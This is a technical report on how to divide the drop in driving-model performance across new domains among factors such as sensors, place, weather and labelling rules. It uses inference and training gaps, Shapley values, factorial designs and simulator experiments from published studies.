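# Attributing cross-domain failures of driving models to individual factors

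## What is lost in a new domain and what could cause it

A driving model is a machine-learned program that turns a vehicle's sensor data into something the vehicle can act on, such as the positions of nearby cars or a path to follow. These models usually do worse when the conditions they are tested in (the target domain) differ from those they were trained in (the source domain). A domain covers everything about a recording, including the streets, the weather, the height of the camera and the habits of the people who labelled the data. Each difference between the source and target domains is a factor, and attribution means working out how much of the drop in performance each factor causes.

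### Models and scores

Perception models find and classify what is around the vehicle. A common task is 3D object detection, in which the model places a 3D box around every car, pedestrian or cyclist and names its class. Trajectory prediction models use the past tracks of those objects, usually together with a map, to forecast where each will be over the next few seconds. End-to-end driving models go from sensor data to the vehicle's own path or controls, though they may still build a map or a list of objects along the way. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "end-to-end" for any system in which training optimizes the whole system for the final driving plan.

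Many detectors work from lidar, a scanner that sends out laser beams and times their reflections to build a cloud of 3D points. More beams generally give a denser cloud. KITTI, a public dataset from around Karlsruhe in Germany, was recorded with a 64-beam lidar, and nuScenes, a later dataset from Boston and Singapore, with a 32-beam one.

The usual score for a detector is average precision (AP). The evaluator ranks the model's boxes by confidence, works down the list and records precision (the share of boxes so far that match a real object) and recall (the share of all real objects found so far). AP averages precision over the range of recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over object classes.

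Benchmarks differ in how they match predicted boxes to true ones. For cars, KITTI requires an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.7, where IoU is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. Suppose the predicted box for a 4 m long car has exactly the right size and direction but sits 0.8 m too far forward. The boxes share 3.2 m of length and together cover 4.8 m, so the IoU is 0.67 and the detector gets no credit. nuScenes instead measures the distance between the box centres on the ground, applies thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, and averages the results. The same box passes at three of the four. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, chose this rule to separate detecting an object from estimating its size and direction, and because even a small position error brings the IoU to zero for a narrow object such as a pedestrian. The choice affects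 attribution because a factor that distorts only the predicted sizes can sharply lower an IoU-based score while barely changing nuScenes mAP.

End-to-end models are evaluated with different metrics. Some tests measure the distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path, or the collision rate. The NAVSIM benchmark scores a four-second plan from 0 to 100 for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Guan and colleagues consider distance from the human path, taken alone, weak evidence of safe driving.

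### One failure, two losses

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the lidar detector PointRCNN separately on each of five datasets and tested every version on all five. They first converted the data to KITTI's format and thinned out the larger sets. The table shows some of their results, given as 3D AP for cars at moderate difficulty, meaning cars within 70 m and at most partly hidden.

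| Trained on | Tested on KITTI | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 68.9 | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| nuScenes | 10.7 | 21.2 | 30.8 |
| Waymo | 13.2 | 13.7 | 67.9 |

In the top row, the KITTI model falls from 68.9 on KITTI to 8.3 on nuScenes, a loss of 60.6 points. The same failure looks much smaller in the nuScenes column, where a PointRCNN trained on nuScenes reaches only 21.2, which is 12.9 points above the KITTI model.

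Richter, Faion and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks*, who worked with a car that carried two types of lidar, gave these comparisons their names. The inference gap is the difference in score when one trained model meets two domains. The training gap is the difference when two models, trained in different domains, meet the same one. Write A(s, t) for the score of a model trained in domain s and tested in domain t:

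- inference gap = A(s, s) − A(s, t)
- training gap = A(t, t) − A(s, t)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves A(s, s) − A(t, t), which here is 68.9 − 21.2 = 47.7 points. This is how much harder nuScenes is than KITTI for a PointRCNN trained on the same dataset it is tested on, so local training data does not remove the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the sparser lidar in nuScenes causes it.

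The inference gap measures how much worse a finished model will do in a new domain. The training gap measures how much local training data would recover, which is what a buyer needs to know. One can't substitute for the other because they can differ widely. From nuScenes to KITTI, the inference gap is only 10.5 points, while the training gap is 58.2. From nuScenes to Waymo, the inference gap is negative because the model scores 9.6 points better on Waymo than on nuScenes. An operator who looked only at that gap would think the move had gone well, yet a detector trained on Waymo would beat the model there by 37.1 points. All these differences are calculated here from the published scores.

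The training gap also calls for some caution, because models trained in different places have usually trained on different amounts of data, in this case 3,712 scenes from KITTI and 11,040 from nuScenes. The gap also compares a model trained only on local data with one trained only on the old data, while most operators would add local recordings to the data they already have.

### Losses measured in 2026

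Models newer than PointRCNN also do worse in new domains. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a test of SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, trained only on the Boston part of nuScenes. Its planned path differed from the human driver's by 0.61 m in Boston and by 1.06 to 1.32 m in three districts of Singapore. This is an inference gap, so it doesn't show how a SparseDrive trained in Singapore would have done. The choice of score also matters here. Two of the districts, One-North and Queenstown, have nearly the same path error, but the collision rate is 0.45% in one and 0.10% in the other.

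In *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a camera-based detector trained only on Singapore data reached an mAP of 10.18 when tested in Boston, against 16.45 for the same detector trained on both cities. The Singapore-only version used 12,435 of the 28,130 training samples, so the 6.3-point gap reflects both the lack of Boston data and the smaller training set.

In a cleaner case, *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) removed Pittsburgh, only 9% of the scenes, from the NAVSIM training data. On Pittsburgh test scenes, the end-to-end model DiffusionDrive scored 85.8 when trained with the city and 75.0 when trained without it. In the other cities, its score changed by half a point. A baseline that used only the car's own motion, with no cameras or lidar, also lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so some of the drop may be unrelated to camera or lidar input.

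Part of the loss may occur because models memorize places in their training data, which doesn't help them in a new domain. In the standard NAVSIM split, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. Poh and colleagues made a second split with separate training and test streets, trained models on each split, and compared them on scenes that neither version had trained on. DiffusionDrive scored 6.9 points higher when trained on the standard split than on the second split in scenes where a drive from the standard training set had passed the same spot in the same direction. The difference was 0.7 points in other scenes.

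*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) had concluded the opposite, that memorised locations do not explain the scores of end-to-end models. It also withheld Pittsburgh, but it used a different model and a benchmark that includes artificially rendered views from beside the recorded path. Poh and colleagues used recorded scenes and leave the question open for rendered ones. On recorded scenes the evidence for memory is strong, since the advantage almost disappears away from the old routes. A home score can therefore include points for remembering the street. The model would lose those points on an unfamiliar street even within its home domain, but an inference gap attributes the loss to the new domain.

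### Six candidate causes

Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2023), in *MDT3D*, trace the losses of lidar detectors to sensors, geography, weather, and differences in object classes and their labels. Geography is broad, so it helps to split it into the place, the objects in it, and the way people behave there, which gives six factors in total.

The sensor factor includes the number of lidar beams, the field of view and the mounting position. For cameras, *DriveE2E* (2025) adds image processing, compression, resolution and frame rate, and notes that data from two vehicles with different sensors can differ enough to hurt a model even at the same intersection. Place means road width, building density, vegetation and the side of the road people drive on. Objects differ in number and shape, and researchers have long disagreed about car size in particular. Weather and light affect the sensors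 unequally. Fog weakens lidar returns. Nightfall seriously affects cameras, but Soum-Fontez and colleagues consider its effect on lidar negligible.

Behaviour covers how people drive, give way and cross the road. It should matter most to trajectory prediction and planning, but even there it rarely changes without other factors changing too. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) points out that the tracks in Waymo's public motion data come from the test vehicle's own perception software and later processing. The sensor therefore affects a prediction model indirectly. A score may also fail to reflect behaviour at all. Löwens and colleagues replaced a planner's camera input with information stored from earlier drives past the same spot, which includes nothing about the current traffic. The planner still scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, against 93.7 with cameras.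 Its score could therefore drop only slightly in a city with very different traffic, even if it drove much worse there.

Unlike the other factors, labels can lower a score without making the driving any worse. *ParisLuco3D* (Sanchez, Soum-Fontez and colleagues, 2023) lists the ways in which datasets differ. One labels traffic cones and another ignores them. Waymo puts cars, trucks and buses into a single vehicle class. Bike lanes belong to the road in one dataset and to the sidewalk in another. Box outlines also vary. Soum-Fontez and colleagues found that a cyclist's box in KITTI includes the rider and is 1.7 m tall on average, while in ONCE, a Chinese dataset, it covers only the bicycle and averages 1.3 m. A detector that learned KITTI's convention loses points under ONCE's even when it has found every cyclist.

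### Why public datasets confound them

Two factors are confounded when they change together in the data, so that nobody can tell their effects apart. Confounding is nearly built into public driving datasets, because each company or university builds its own vehicle, drives it in cities it chooses and writes its own labelling rules. The figures below, from Wang and colleagues, Caesar and colleagues, and Soum-Fontez and colleagues, show how much changes between KITTI and nuScenes.

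| Factor | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 64-beam lidar | 32-beam lidar |
| Place | Karlsruhe area | Boston and Singapore |
| Objects: average car length | 3.9 m | 4.6 m |
| Objects: pedestrians per scan | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| Weather and light | clear, daytime | 19.4% rain, 11.6% night |
| Labels | 8 object types, front view only | 23 object types, all directions |

The table has no row for behaviour because neither dataset has a simple figure for it, though behaviour surely differs too. The single score of 8.3 combines the effects of all these differences. Wang and colleagues reduced the differences by using only cars and the front view, but most of those in the table remain. One score cannot determine the sizes of six unknown effects, and a third dataset would add not only another score but also a new vehicle, set of cities and rulebook.

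The factors are also hard to measure separately. Beam count, for example, is an unreliable proxy for how well a lidar captures cars. ONCE, with 40 beams, averages 424 points per car, while KITTI, with 64, averages 253. Soum-Fontez and colleagues attribute this to the narrow, crowded streets of Chinese cities, where other cars are closer. Comparing the two datasets to measure the effect of beam count would therefore mix in the effect of street width.

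Careful design can reduce this confounding but seldom removes all of it. Sanchez and colleagues recorded in Paris with the same lidar model as nuScenes, which ought to isolate the change of place, but they mounted it on a van about 3.7 m above the ground, so the sensor's height changed too. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) found no public dataset in which two complete camera rigs at different heights film the same scenes. They argue that existing studies on real data therefore inevitably mix the effects of sensor and environment. Confounding can also make a method look better than it is. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) warns that a test of whether a system recognises unfamiliar driving may reward it for noticing a different resolution or colour grading if the clips come from several datasets.

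The SparseDrive result is easier to interpret than most because Caesar and colleagues drove identical cars with identical sensor layouts in both cities and labelled the data under one set of rules. The rig therefore cannot explain the loss in Singapore. The remaining possible causes are left-hand traffic, different buildings and vehicles, local driving habits and weather.

### What an attribution is for

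Collecting and properly labelling new recordings from the new car in the new city would address most factors at once, but it is expensive. Attribution shows an operator whether a cheaper remedy would be enough. If most of the loss comes from the sensor, the existing recordings may be worth correcting. Embacher and colleagues reconstruct recorded scenes and render them again from the camera positions of another vehicle, so the old labels can be reused. If the loss comes from the place or its traffic, correcting the sensor data will not help much, and the money should go on local data. If it comes from labelling rules, a fairer test is needed. If the factors are hard to separate, or do more harm together than separately, it is sensible to test the exact combination for longer before putting it on the road.

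The operator also has to decide which gap to divide among the factors. Richter and colleagues found that the inference gap and the training gap respond to different remedies, and the two can differ greatly in size. Whether a KITTI-trained detector is fit for Boston and Singapore depends on the whole drop of 60.6 points. On the 2020 figures, buying local data to reverse that drop would have recovered 12.9 points.

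## Defining one factor's share of the loss

Several reasonable definitions of a factor's share of a loss can give different answers on the same test results, even about whether the factor did any harm. All of them use one trained model's scores as the test conditions change from source to target, a few factors at a time. Let N be the set of all n factors that differ between the two domains. Let v(S) be the model's score when the factors in the set S have their target values and all others keep their source values. Then v(∅) is the source score, v(N) is the target score, and the joint loss v(∅) − v(N) is the inference gap, provided the list of factors is complete.

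For a factor i:

- single-change effect = v(∅) − v({i})
- last-change effect = v(N∖{i}) − v(N)
- Shapley value = the sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of w(S) × [v(S) − v(S ∪ {i})], where w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

For all the factors together:

- interaction = joint loss − the sum of the single-change effects

A positive effect is a loss and a negative effect is a gain. If the interaction is negative, the factors together cause less loss than the sum of their separate effects, and if it is positive, they cause more.

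The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among cooperating players. If the factors change one by one in some order, the score drops by some amount when factor i changes. Factor i's Shapley value is the average of that drop over all possible orders. In the formula, |S| is the number of factors in S, and w(S) is the fraction of orders in which exactly those factors change before i. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses the same construction to explain why a machine-learning model does worse in a new environment, but estimates v(S) from existing data.

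### A worked example with two factors

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested camera-based driving models in closed loop, where a model's steering determines what its camera captures next. They trained one model only on rural drives on dry summer days and published its scores, out of 100, for all four combinations of scene and time.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
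| Rural | 100 | 92.1 |
| Urban | 60.6 | 84.8 |

Here the source is rural day and the target is urban night. The joint loss is 100 − 84.8 = 15.2 points. We calculated the effects below, with 95% margins for sampling error.

| | Scene (rural to urban) | Time (day to night) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-change effect | 39.4 ± 9.6 | 7.9 ± 5.3 |
| Last-change effect | 7.3 ± 8.8 | −24.2 ± 11.9 |
| Shapley value | 23.35 ± 6.5 | −8.15 ± 6.5 |

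The model's performance drops 15.2 points between rural roads by day and town at night, but each factor's share of that loss depends on which factor the tester changes first. If the tester changes the scene first, the move to town accounts for a 39.4-point drop and night for a 24.2-point gain, because the model drives better in town at night than by day. If the tester changes the time of day first, night accounts for a 7.9-point drop and the move to town for a further 7.3.

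The two single-change effects add up to 47.3 points, so the interaction is 15.2 − 47.3 = −32.1. With two factors, a factor's Shapley value is the average of its single-change and last-change effects, which equals its single-change effect plus half the interaction. This gives 39.4 − 16.05 = 23.35 for the scene and 7.9 − 16.05 = −8.15 for night. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes the same rule for dividing variance among independent inputs.

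Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting at night may restore edges that help the model steer, but they did not test this.

### Sampling error

The margins in the table assume 100 independent episodes for each combination, the number in the published protocol. If each episode either succeeded or failed, the standard error of a success rate p would be √(p(1 − p)/100). A count of successes among 100 episodes can't produce a score such as 60.6, so the scores may average the share of each route that the model completed. In that case the formula still gives an upper bound on the standard error, because scores between 0 and 1 with mean p vary most when every score is either 0 or 1.

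It gives standard errors of 4.9 points for urban day, 2.7 for rural night and 3.6 for urban night. It gives zero for rural day, which is too optimistic because the true rate could still be as low as about 97% after 100 perfect episodes. The interaction combines all four scores, so its standard error is √(4.9² + 2.7² + 3.6²) = 6.6 points and its 95% range runs from about −45 to −19.

The negative interaction is therefore very unlikely to be due to sampling chance, but the last-change effect of the scene could be zero. Night's Shapley value is probably negative, though its range extends nearly to zero. Reducing the interaction's margin from 13 points to 3 would require about 1,900 episodes per combination. The true errors may also be larger, because episodes that replay the same recorded drive resemble one another and the calculation omits how much the scores would change if the model were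 retrained.

### How many conditions to test

Measuring the single-change effects requires n + 1 test conditions, the source and one for each factor. Measuring the joint loss also requires the target condition, which makes n + 2. Adding the last-change effects brings the total to 2n + 2 when there are at least three factors. An exact Shapley value requires all 2ⁿ combinations. For six factors, these counts are 7, 8, 14 and 64.

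Dividing the inference gap requires only another round of testing for each condition. To divide the training gap, a tester would keep the target domain as the test and vary the training data, which means training a new model for every combination. Mallak and Maalouf report that a full training run takes about four days, so training 64 models one after another would take about 256 days.

A full factorial design tests every combination of factors. A fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset and estimates each factor's average effect by comparing the conditions where it has changed with those where it hasn't. Testing fewer combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart, which is called aliasing. Mallak and Maalouf's results show how serious this problem can be. Their table includes the same four combinations with animals on the road instead of cars, which makes eight conditions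 for three factors.

| | Cars | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Rural day | 100 | 97.3 |
| Rural night | 92.1 | 86.2 |
| Urban day | 60.6 | 63.6 |
| Urban night | 84.8 | 86.0 |

Over all eight conditions, changing cars to animals lowers performance by an average of 1.1 points. Suppose the tester can run only half of the conditions and picks rural day with cars (100), urban night with cars (84.8), urban day with animals (63.6) and rural night with animals (86.2). This is a standard half fraction, in which every factor has its target value in two of the four conditions. The car conditions average 92.4 and the animal conditions 74.9, so the change to animals seems to lower performance by 17.5 points. This estimate is wrong because animals appear only where exactly one of the other two factors has changed, so the large interaction between scene and time is counted as an effect of the animals.

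With more factors, the tester can choose which effects to mix. For five factors in 16 conditions, the usual design in the textbook chapter *Fractional factorial designs* mixes each main effect with a four-factor interaction and each two-factor interaction with a three-factor one. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum*, a plan for a trial of HIV support programmes, accepts a 16-condition design because its theory predicts no sizeable interactions of three or more components. Using only eight conditions is riskier. In a floor-wax experiment with five factors and eight conditions, described in Rocke's *Fractional Factorial Designs* (2025), each main effect is mixed with at least one two-factor interaction.

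The eight-run kind of design looks unsafe for driving models because a two-factor interaction can exceed 30 points. The scene-time interaction is −32.1 points with cars on the road and −33.5 with animals, so a second set of episodes supports it. It is less clear whether three-factor interactions are small enough to ignore, because the one estimated from the eight scores is −1.4 points with a margin of about 19 either way.

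### The case against changing one factor at a time

Sensitivity analysis studies how much each uncertain input of a mathematical model contributes to the uncertainty of its output. Specialists in the field have long objected to one-at-a-time tests, which correspond to single-change effects in this report. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni) proves geometrically that these tests are inefficient, and *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) repeats the argument.

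Three inputs can be represented as the dimensions of a cube, with their usual values at its centre. Moving one input at a time to its limits reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. These points all lie on the sphere that just fits inside the cube, which fills about half the cube's volume. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere contains only 0.25% of the possible combinations. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs, which one-at-a-time tests would miss.

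The volume argument applies only in part to driving models, because an operator with a particular target doesn't need to explore the whole cube. With two values per factor, the source is one corner and the target is the opposite one. One-at-a-time tests never reach the target corner, and their results predict the score there only if the effects are additive. In the four-cell example, they predict a loss of 47.3 points, about three times the actual loss.

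Saltelli and colleagues also explain why modellers keep changing one input at a time. If only one input moved, any change in the output must come from it, and the model's code is less likely to crash when fewer inputs leave their usual values. The first reason is a good one, because a single-change effect validly measures what one change does under source conditions. It misleads only when someone reads it as a share of the joint loss.

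### Points, ratios and the limits of the score

Whether two factors interact depends on how one measures their effects. Suppose a model scores 80 in the source domain, 40 after either of two changes, and 10 after both. In points, each change alone lowers the score by 40, which predicts a joint loss of 80. The actual loss is 70, so the factors seem to do less harm together than their separate effects predict. In ratios, each change alone halves the score, which predicts a score of 20 after both. The actual score is 10, so the factors seem to do more harm together than predicted.

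If the source score is 100 and two changes separately lower it by a and b points, adding the losses predicts a score of 100 − a − b for both together, while multiplying the proportions retained predicts a score ab/100 higher. These predictions differ whenever both changes have an effect on their own, so there must then be an interaction on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes for medical studies.

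In the four-cell example, the interaction has the same direction on both scales. Addition predicts a score of 52.7 for urban night and multiplication predicts 55.8, both far below the real score of 84.8. But the shares depend on the scale. In points, the scene's Shapley value is 154% of the joint loss and night's is −54%. With logarithms of the scores, which turn ratios into sums, the shares are 177% and −77%. A third common scale, the odds of success, cannot be used here because the rural day score of 100 makes the odds infinite.

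*Annual Research Review*, an article about neurodevelopmental disorders, reports general agreement that differences in absolute rates suit public health, whereas ratios suit a process in which one cause acts first and another acts on the result. For driving, absolute differences suit an operator who wants to know how many more episodes will fail. Ratios may suit an engineer whose detector first loses some objects and whose tracker then loses some of the rest.

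The limits of the scoring scale also distort shares. The KITTI-trained detector scored 8.3 on nuScenes. If changing the lidar alone had brought it down to 10, no further change could have lowered the score by more than 10 points, however harmful that change would have been with the old lidar. The floor at zero therefore creates negative interactions. It can't explain the one between scene and time, because in that case the model scored higher after both changes than after the scene change alone. A ceiling can hide the damage from one change and attribute it to the next, because a model that easily scores 100 may lose its spare margin to the first change without losing a point.

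### How the list of factors affects the shares

Shapley values depend on what the analyst chooses to count as one factor. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding a redundant copy of one input changes every input's share, even though the model's output stays the same.

The same thing happens with the four driving scores. If night is split into two factors, say darkness and headlights, and changing either one has the full effect of night, the scene's Shapley value falls from 23.35 to 18.0 points and the two halves of night get −1.4 each. If changing one half has no effect unless the other changes too, the scene's value instead rises to 28.7 and each half gets −6.75. The published scores and the joint loss are the same in all three versions.

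This matters for the six candidate causes because three of them are parts of geography. If geography were treated as one factor instead of three, the same tests could give the sensor a different share. One safeguard is to fix the broad groups first, compute a Shapley value for each, and then divide each group's value among its parts. Zhang and colleagues choose their factors from a causal diagram. Under that approach, ONCE's narrow streets would be a factor, but their effects, closer cars and higher lidar point counts, would not.

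Some combinations of factors, such as snow in summer, are not realistic test conditions, even though a model trained in summer may have to drive in snow. A simulator might render such a scene anyway, and the score would then partly reflect how the model reacts to conditions it will never meet. Kumar and colleagues raise this objection to methods that replace inputs independently of one another. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that Shapley values mislead partly because they count sets of inputs that should be excluded.

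One response is to average only over realistic orders, in which winter always comes before snow. Kumar and colleagues discuss this variant, known as asymmetric Shapley values, and object that its results depend on the analyst's prior beliefs about the causes. It is simpler to treat a rare pair such as winter and snow as one factor. Mallak and Maalouf's scores for this model do not allow the two to be separated, because they include snow only in winter and winter only with snow. The model scored 99.1 with both, so together they account for a loss of 0.9 points.

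### For and against Shapley values

The main argument for Shapley values is that they add up to the joint loss without depending on an arbitrary ordering of the factors. Economists face the same difficulty when they divide a change among its causes. In *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) recommend Shapley-type values because other decompositions may not add up and often depend on the order of the changes. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) notes that Shapley values still sum to the total when inputs depend on one another, though they need many model runs. When there are many factors, a tester can reduce the number of runs by averaging over a random sample of orders.

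There is also a uniqueness proof. The Shapley value is the only division of the full joint loss that meets three conditions:

- Two factors with identical effects in every situation get equal shares.
- A factor that never changes the score gets zero.
- If one adds two scores together, each factor's share of the sum is the sum of its shares.

Kumar and colleagues doubt the third condition, additivity, because the sum of two games often has no clear meaning. Without additivity, one could divide the joint loss equally among all factors that have any effect, which would give scene and night 7.6 points each. But additivity is natural for driving scores. It means, for example, that a factor's share of the loss in mAP equals the average of its shares for the individual object classes.

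Their stronger objection is that an average over orders doesn't correspond to any particular action. Suppose rain and low sun cause no loss separately but a 20-point loss together. Each gets a Shapley value of 10, yet removing either one would recover all 20 points. In the four-cell example, the scene's Shapley value is 23.35, but a model already driving at night would gain only 7.3 points by moving from town to country. The last-change effect equals the actual gain in both cases. Last-change effects don't have to add up to the joint loss, but that isn't a problem for someone choosing a single repair.

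A factor that matters can also have a Shapley value near zero. If a change lowers the score by 10 points in one order and raises it by 10 in the other, its value is zero. Night comes fairly close to this, since its −8.15 averages a loss on rural roads with a much larger gain in town. The value is useful for dividing a whole loss when no order is more natural than another, but anyone who publishes it should also publish the v(S) scores, of which there are only four for two factors.

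Even the last-change effect predicts the result of a repair only if the repair returns the factor to its original value. An engineer can sometimes correct for a different sensor but can't change the time of day. The usual remedy for failures at night is to add night recordings to the training data, which changes the model and with it every v(S). When Mallak and Maalouf added rural night drives, the score for daytime urban driving rose from 60.6 to 70.1, although the time of day there had not changed. With 100 episodes per condition, that rise is within sampling error.

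## Changing driving conditions in a simulator

In a simulator, a tester can turn day into night and leave the road, the traffic and the car as they were. The tester can therefore measure the score v(S) for any combination of conditions the software can control. The method works only if everything else stays the same. The most detailed study so far used a simulator that can ensure this for only one of the study's five factors.

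### The procedure

1. Choose the factors and give each a source level and at least one target level. In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), for instance, sensor specialists list what might affect a sensor's detection distance and set a low and a high level for each item.
2. Fix a set of routes and the random seeds that control the traffic.
3. Run the model on every route with all factors at their source levels.
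4. Change one factor and run the same routes with the same seeds. Then do the same for pairs of factors, and for triples if time allows.
5. Subtract the scores route by route, so that differences in difficulty between routes cancel out.

Traffic can differ between two simulator runs even when they use the same random seed. In CARLA, the open-source simulator that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues presented in *CARLA* (2017), the same seed produces the same vehicles and pedestrians. But these also try to avoid other road users, so their movements can change as soon as the tested model drives differently in the rain.

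The test should be in closed loop because steering errors accumulate. *VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang et al., 2021) compared a camera-based driving model trained to copy human steering with one trained to copy a controller that could read the simulator's internal state and showed how to recover from bad positions. On daytime recordings, the human-trained model's squared steering error was about a fifth of the controller-trained model's. In closed loop, however, the human-trained model crashed in 8% of daytime episodes, compared with 0.2% for the other. It could not get back once it had drifted off the human path, and comparing its steering with recordings does not test recovery.

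Even in closed-loop tests, a poorly chosen metric can hide a drop in performance. Bench2Drive, the dominant closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end models, includes a comfort score that is supposed to measure smooth driving. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that across eight models, this score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time a car spent standing still. If fog made a model stop and stay stopped, its driving would therefore seem more comfortable by this measure.

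### Rendered worlds and reprojected recordings

The CARLA simulator draws the whole scene from 3D models. Its first version had two towns and 18 combinations of light and weather. The weather can be changed while keeping the same roads, but changing the town replaces the street layout, buildings and surface textures all at once, so "town" combines several factors even in simulation.

*SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset for testing perception models, generated in CARLA. It has 4,250 driving sequences with constant conditions, and every combination of conditions is equally common among them. The sequences start from random states instead of following matched routes, so comparisons between conditions rely on route differences averaging out. Sun and colleagues trained models on clear daytime scenes, then tested them with either the weather or the time of day changed. The table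 shows two of these models, a detector scored by mAP and a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| | Clear day | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 46.9 | 41.3 | 21.0 | 15.4 |
| Segmentation | 83.6 | 54.6 | 62.4 | 42.8 |

Night is the worst condition for both the detector and the segmentation model. The detector loses only 5.6 points in rain and 25.9 in fog, while the segmentation model loses more in rain (29.0) than in fog (21.2). The ranking of weather conditions therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

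The main weakness of rendering is that the size of an effect depends on how the software draws rain. Sun and colleagues compared their results with BDD100K, a dataset of real driving, and found that models ranked similarly and got worse in similar conditions, but the sizes of the effects could differ greatly. In SHIFT, an ordinary segmentation model's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its actual accuracy, rose from 3.3% on clear days to 64.3% in rain, while in the real data it fell from 9.6% to 7.7%. As a safeguard, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running a failing test in three simulators and blaming the driving system only if the test fails in all of them.

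VISTA avoids artificial scenery by starting from real recordings. At each step it updates the car's position, finds the image recorded nearest to that position, projects the image's pixels into 3D using estimated depth, and redraws them from the car's viewpoint. Wang, Amini and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation*, added other vehicles by rendering 3D models into the recorded scene, so a tester can change the other road users and keep the same road. But VISTA needs a different recording to change day to night or summer to winter.

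### New towns and new weather in CARLA

In 2017, Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran an early factorial test of driving agents in four combinations of town and weather. One agent was a modular pipeline, with separate software for perception, planning and control. Another learned by imitating human drivers. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each of these two agents reached its goal. The last column is the interaction between town and weather, calculated for this report.

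| Agent and task | Training conditions | New weather | New town | Both new | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, in traffic | 77 | 89 | 24 | 44 | −8 |
| Imitation, in traffic | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 | −5 |
| Modular, straight road | 98 | 100 | 92 | 50 | 44 |
| Imitation, straight road | 95 | 98 | 97 | 80 | 20 |

In traffic, the new town lowers the two agents' scores by 53 and 45 points, while new weather lowers the imitation agent's score by one point and raises the modular agent's. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute this to the training, which included four kinds of weather but only one town. The new weather also happened to suit the modular agent's perception software. These results therefore don't show that weather generally matters less than place. Route length also differed between the towns. The average free-navigation route was 770 m in the first town and 360 m in the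 second, which should have made the new town easier.

On straight roads, however, the two changes together lower the modular agent's success rate by 48 points, although neither alone lowers it by more than 6. This is because the agent's perception software failed systematically in complex weather in unfamiliar surroundings. With the published 25 episodes per condition, the 44-point interaction has a 95% margin of about 23 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two interactions in traffic have margins of over 30 points and could be zero.

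In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of traffic more cleanly by using the same start and goal positions for an empty town, regular traffic and dense traffic. None of the methods they compared could handle dense traffic reliably. They also found that performance in new conditions varied considerably when they retrained the same model with different random starting weights or a different order of examples. Reducing that variation requires several training runs, because more test episodes can't reduce it.

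### Five factors in VISTA

Mallak and Maalouf extended this kind of test to five factors in 2026:

- scene: rural or urban
- season: spring, summer, fall or winter
- weather: dry, rain or snow
- time: day or night
- other road users: cars or animals

That makes 96 possible combinations. The results for models trained on dry rural summer days with cars cover 16 of them, including the training condition. Each condition has 100 episodes of 200 simulation steps, or 6.7 seconds of driving each. The route score is the share of an episode's steps completed before a failure. Such short episodes mainly test whether a model can stay in its lane and avoid obstacles.

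The models range from a simple fully connected network to vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Some were trained only on the driving data, while others used features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, large image models already trained on huge collections of pictures. Mallak and Maalouf did not train these image models further. The table shows average scores by the number of factors changed.

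| Model | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| Plain vision transformer | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Transformer on DINO features | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| Transformer on CLIP features | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 |
| Transformer on BLIP-2 features | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 |

The plain transformer scored 100 in its training condition and lost half its score after three changes, while every model with pretrained features stayed above 80. A version that saw 16 consecutive images instead of one fell only from 61.0 to 60.5 after the first change. It was already failing often in its training condition, so its score had less room to fall, though Mallak and Maalouf call the small drop resilience.

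Averaged over models, the losses relative to each model's home score were:

| Change | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
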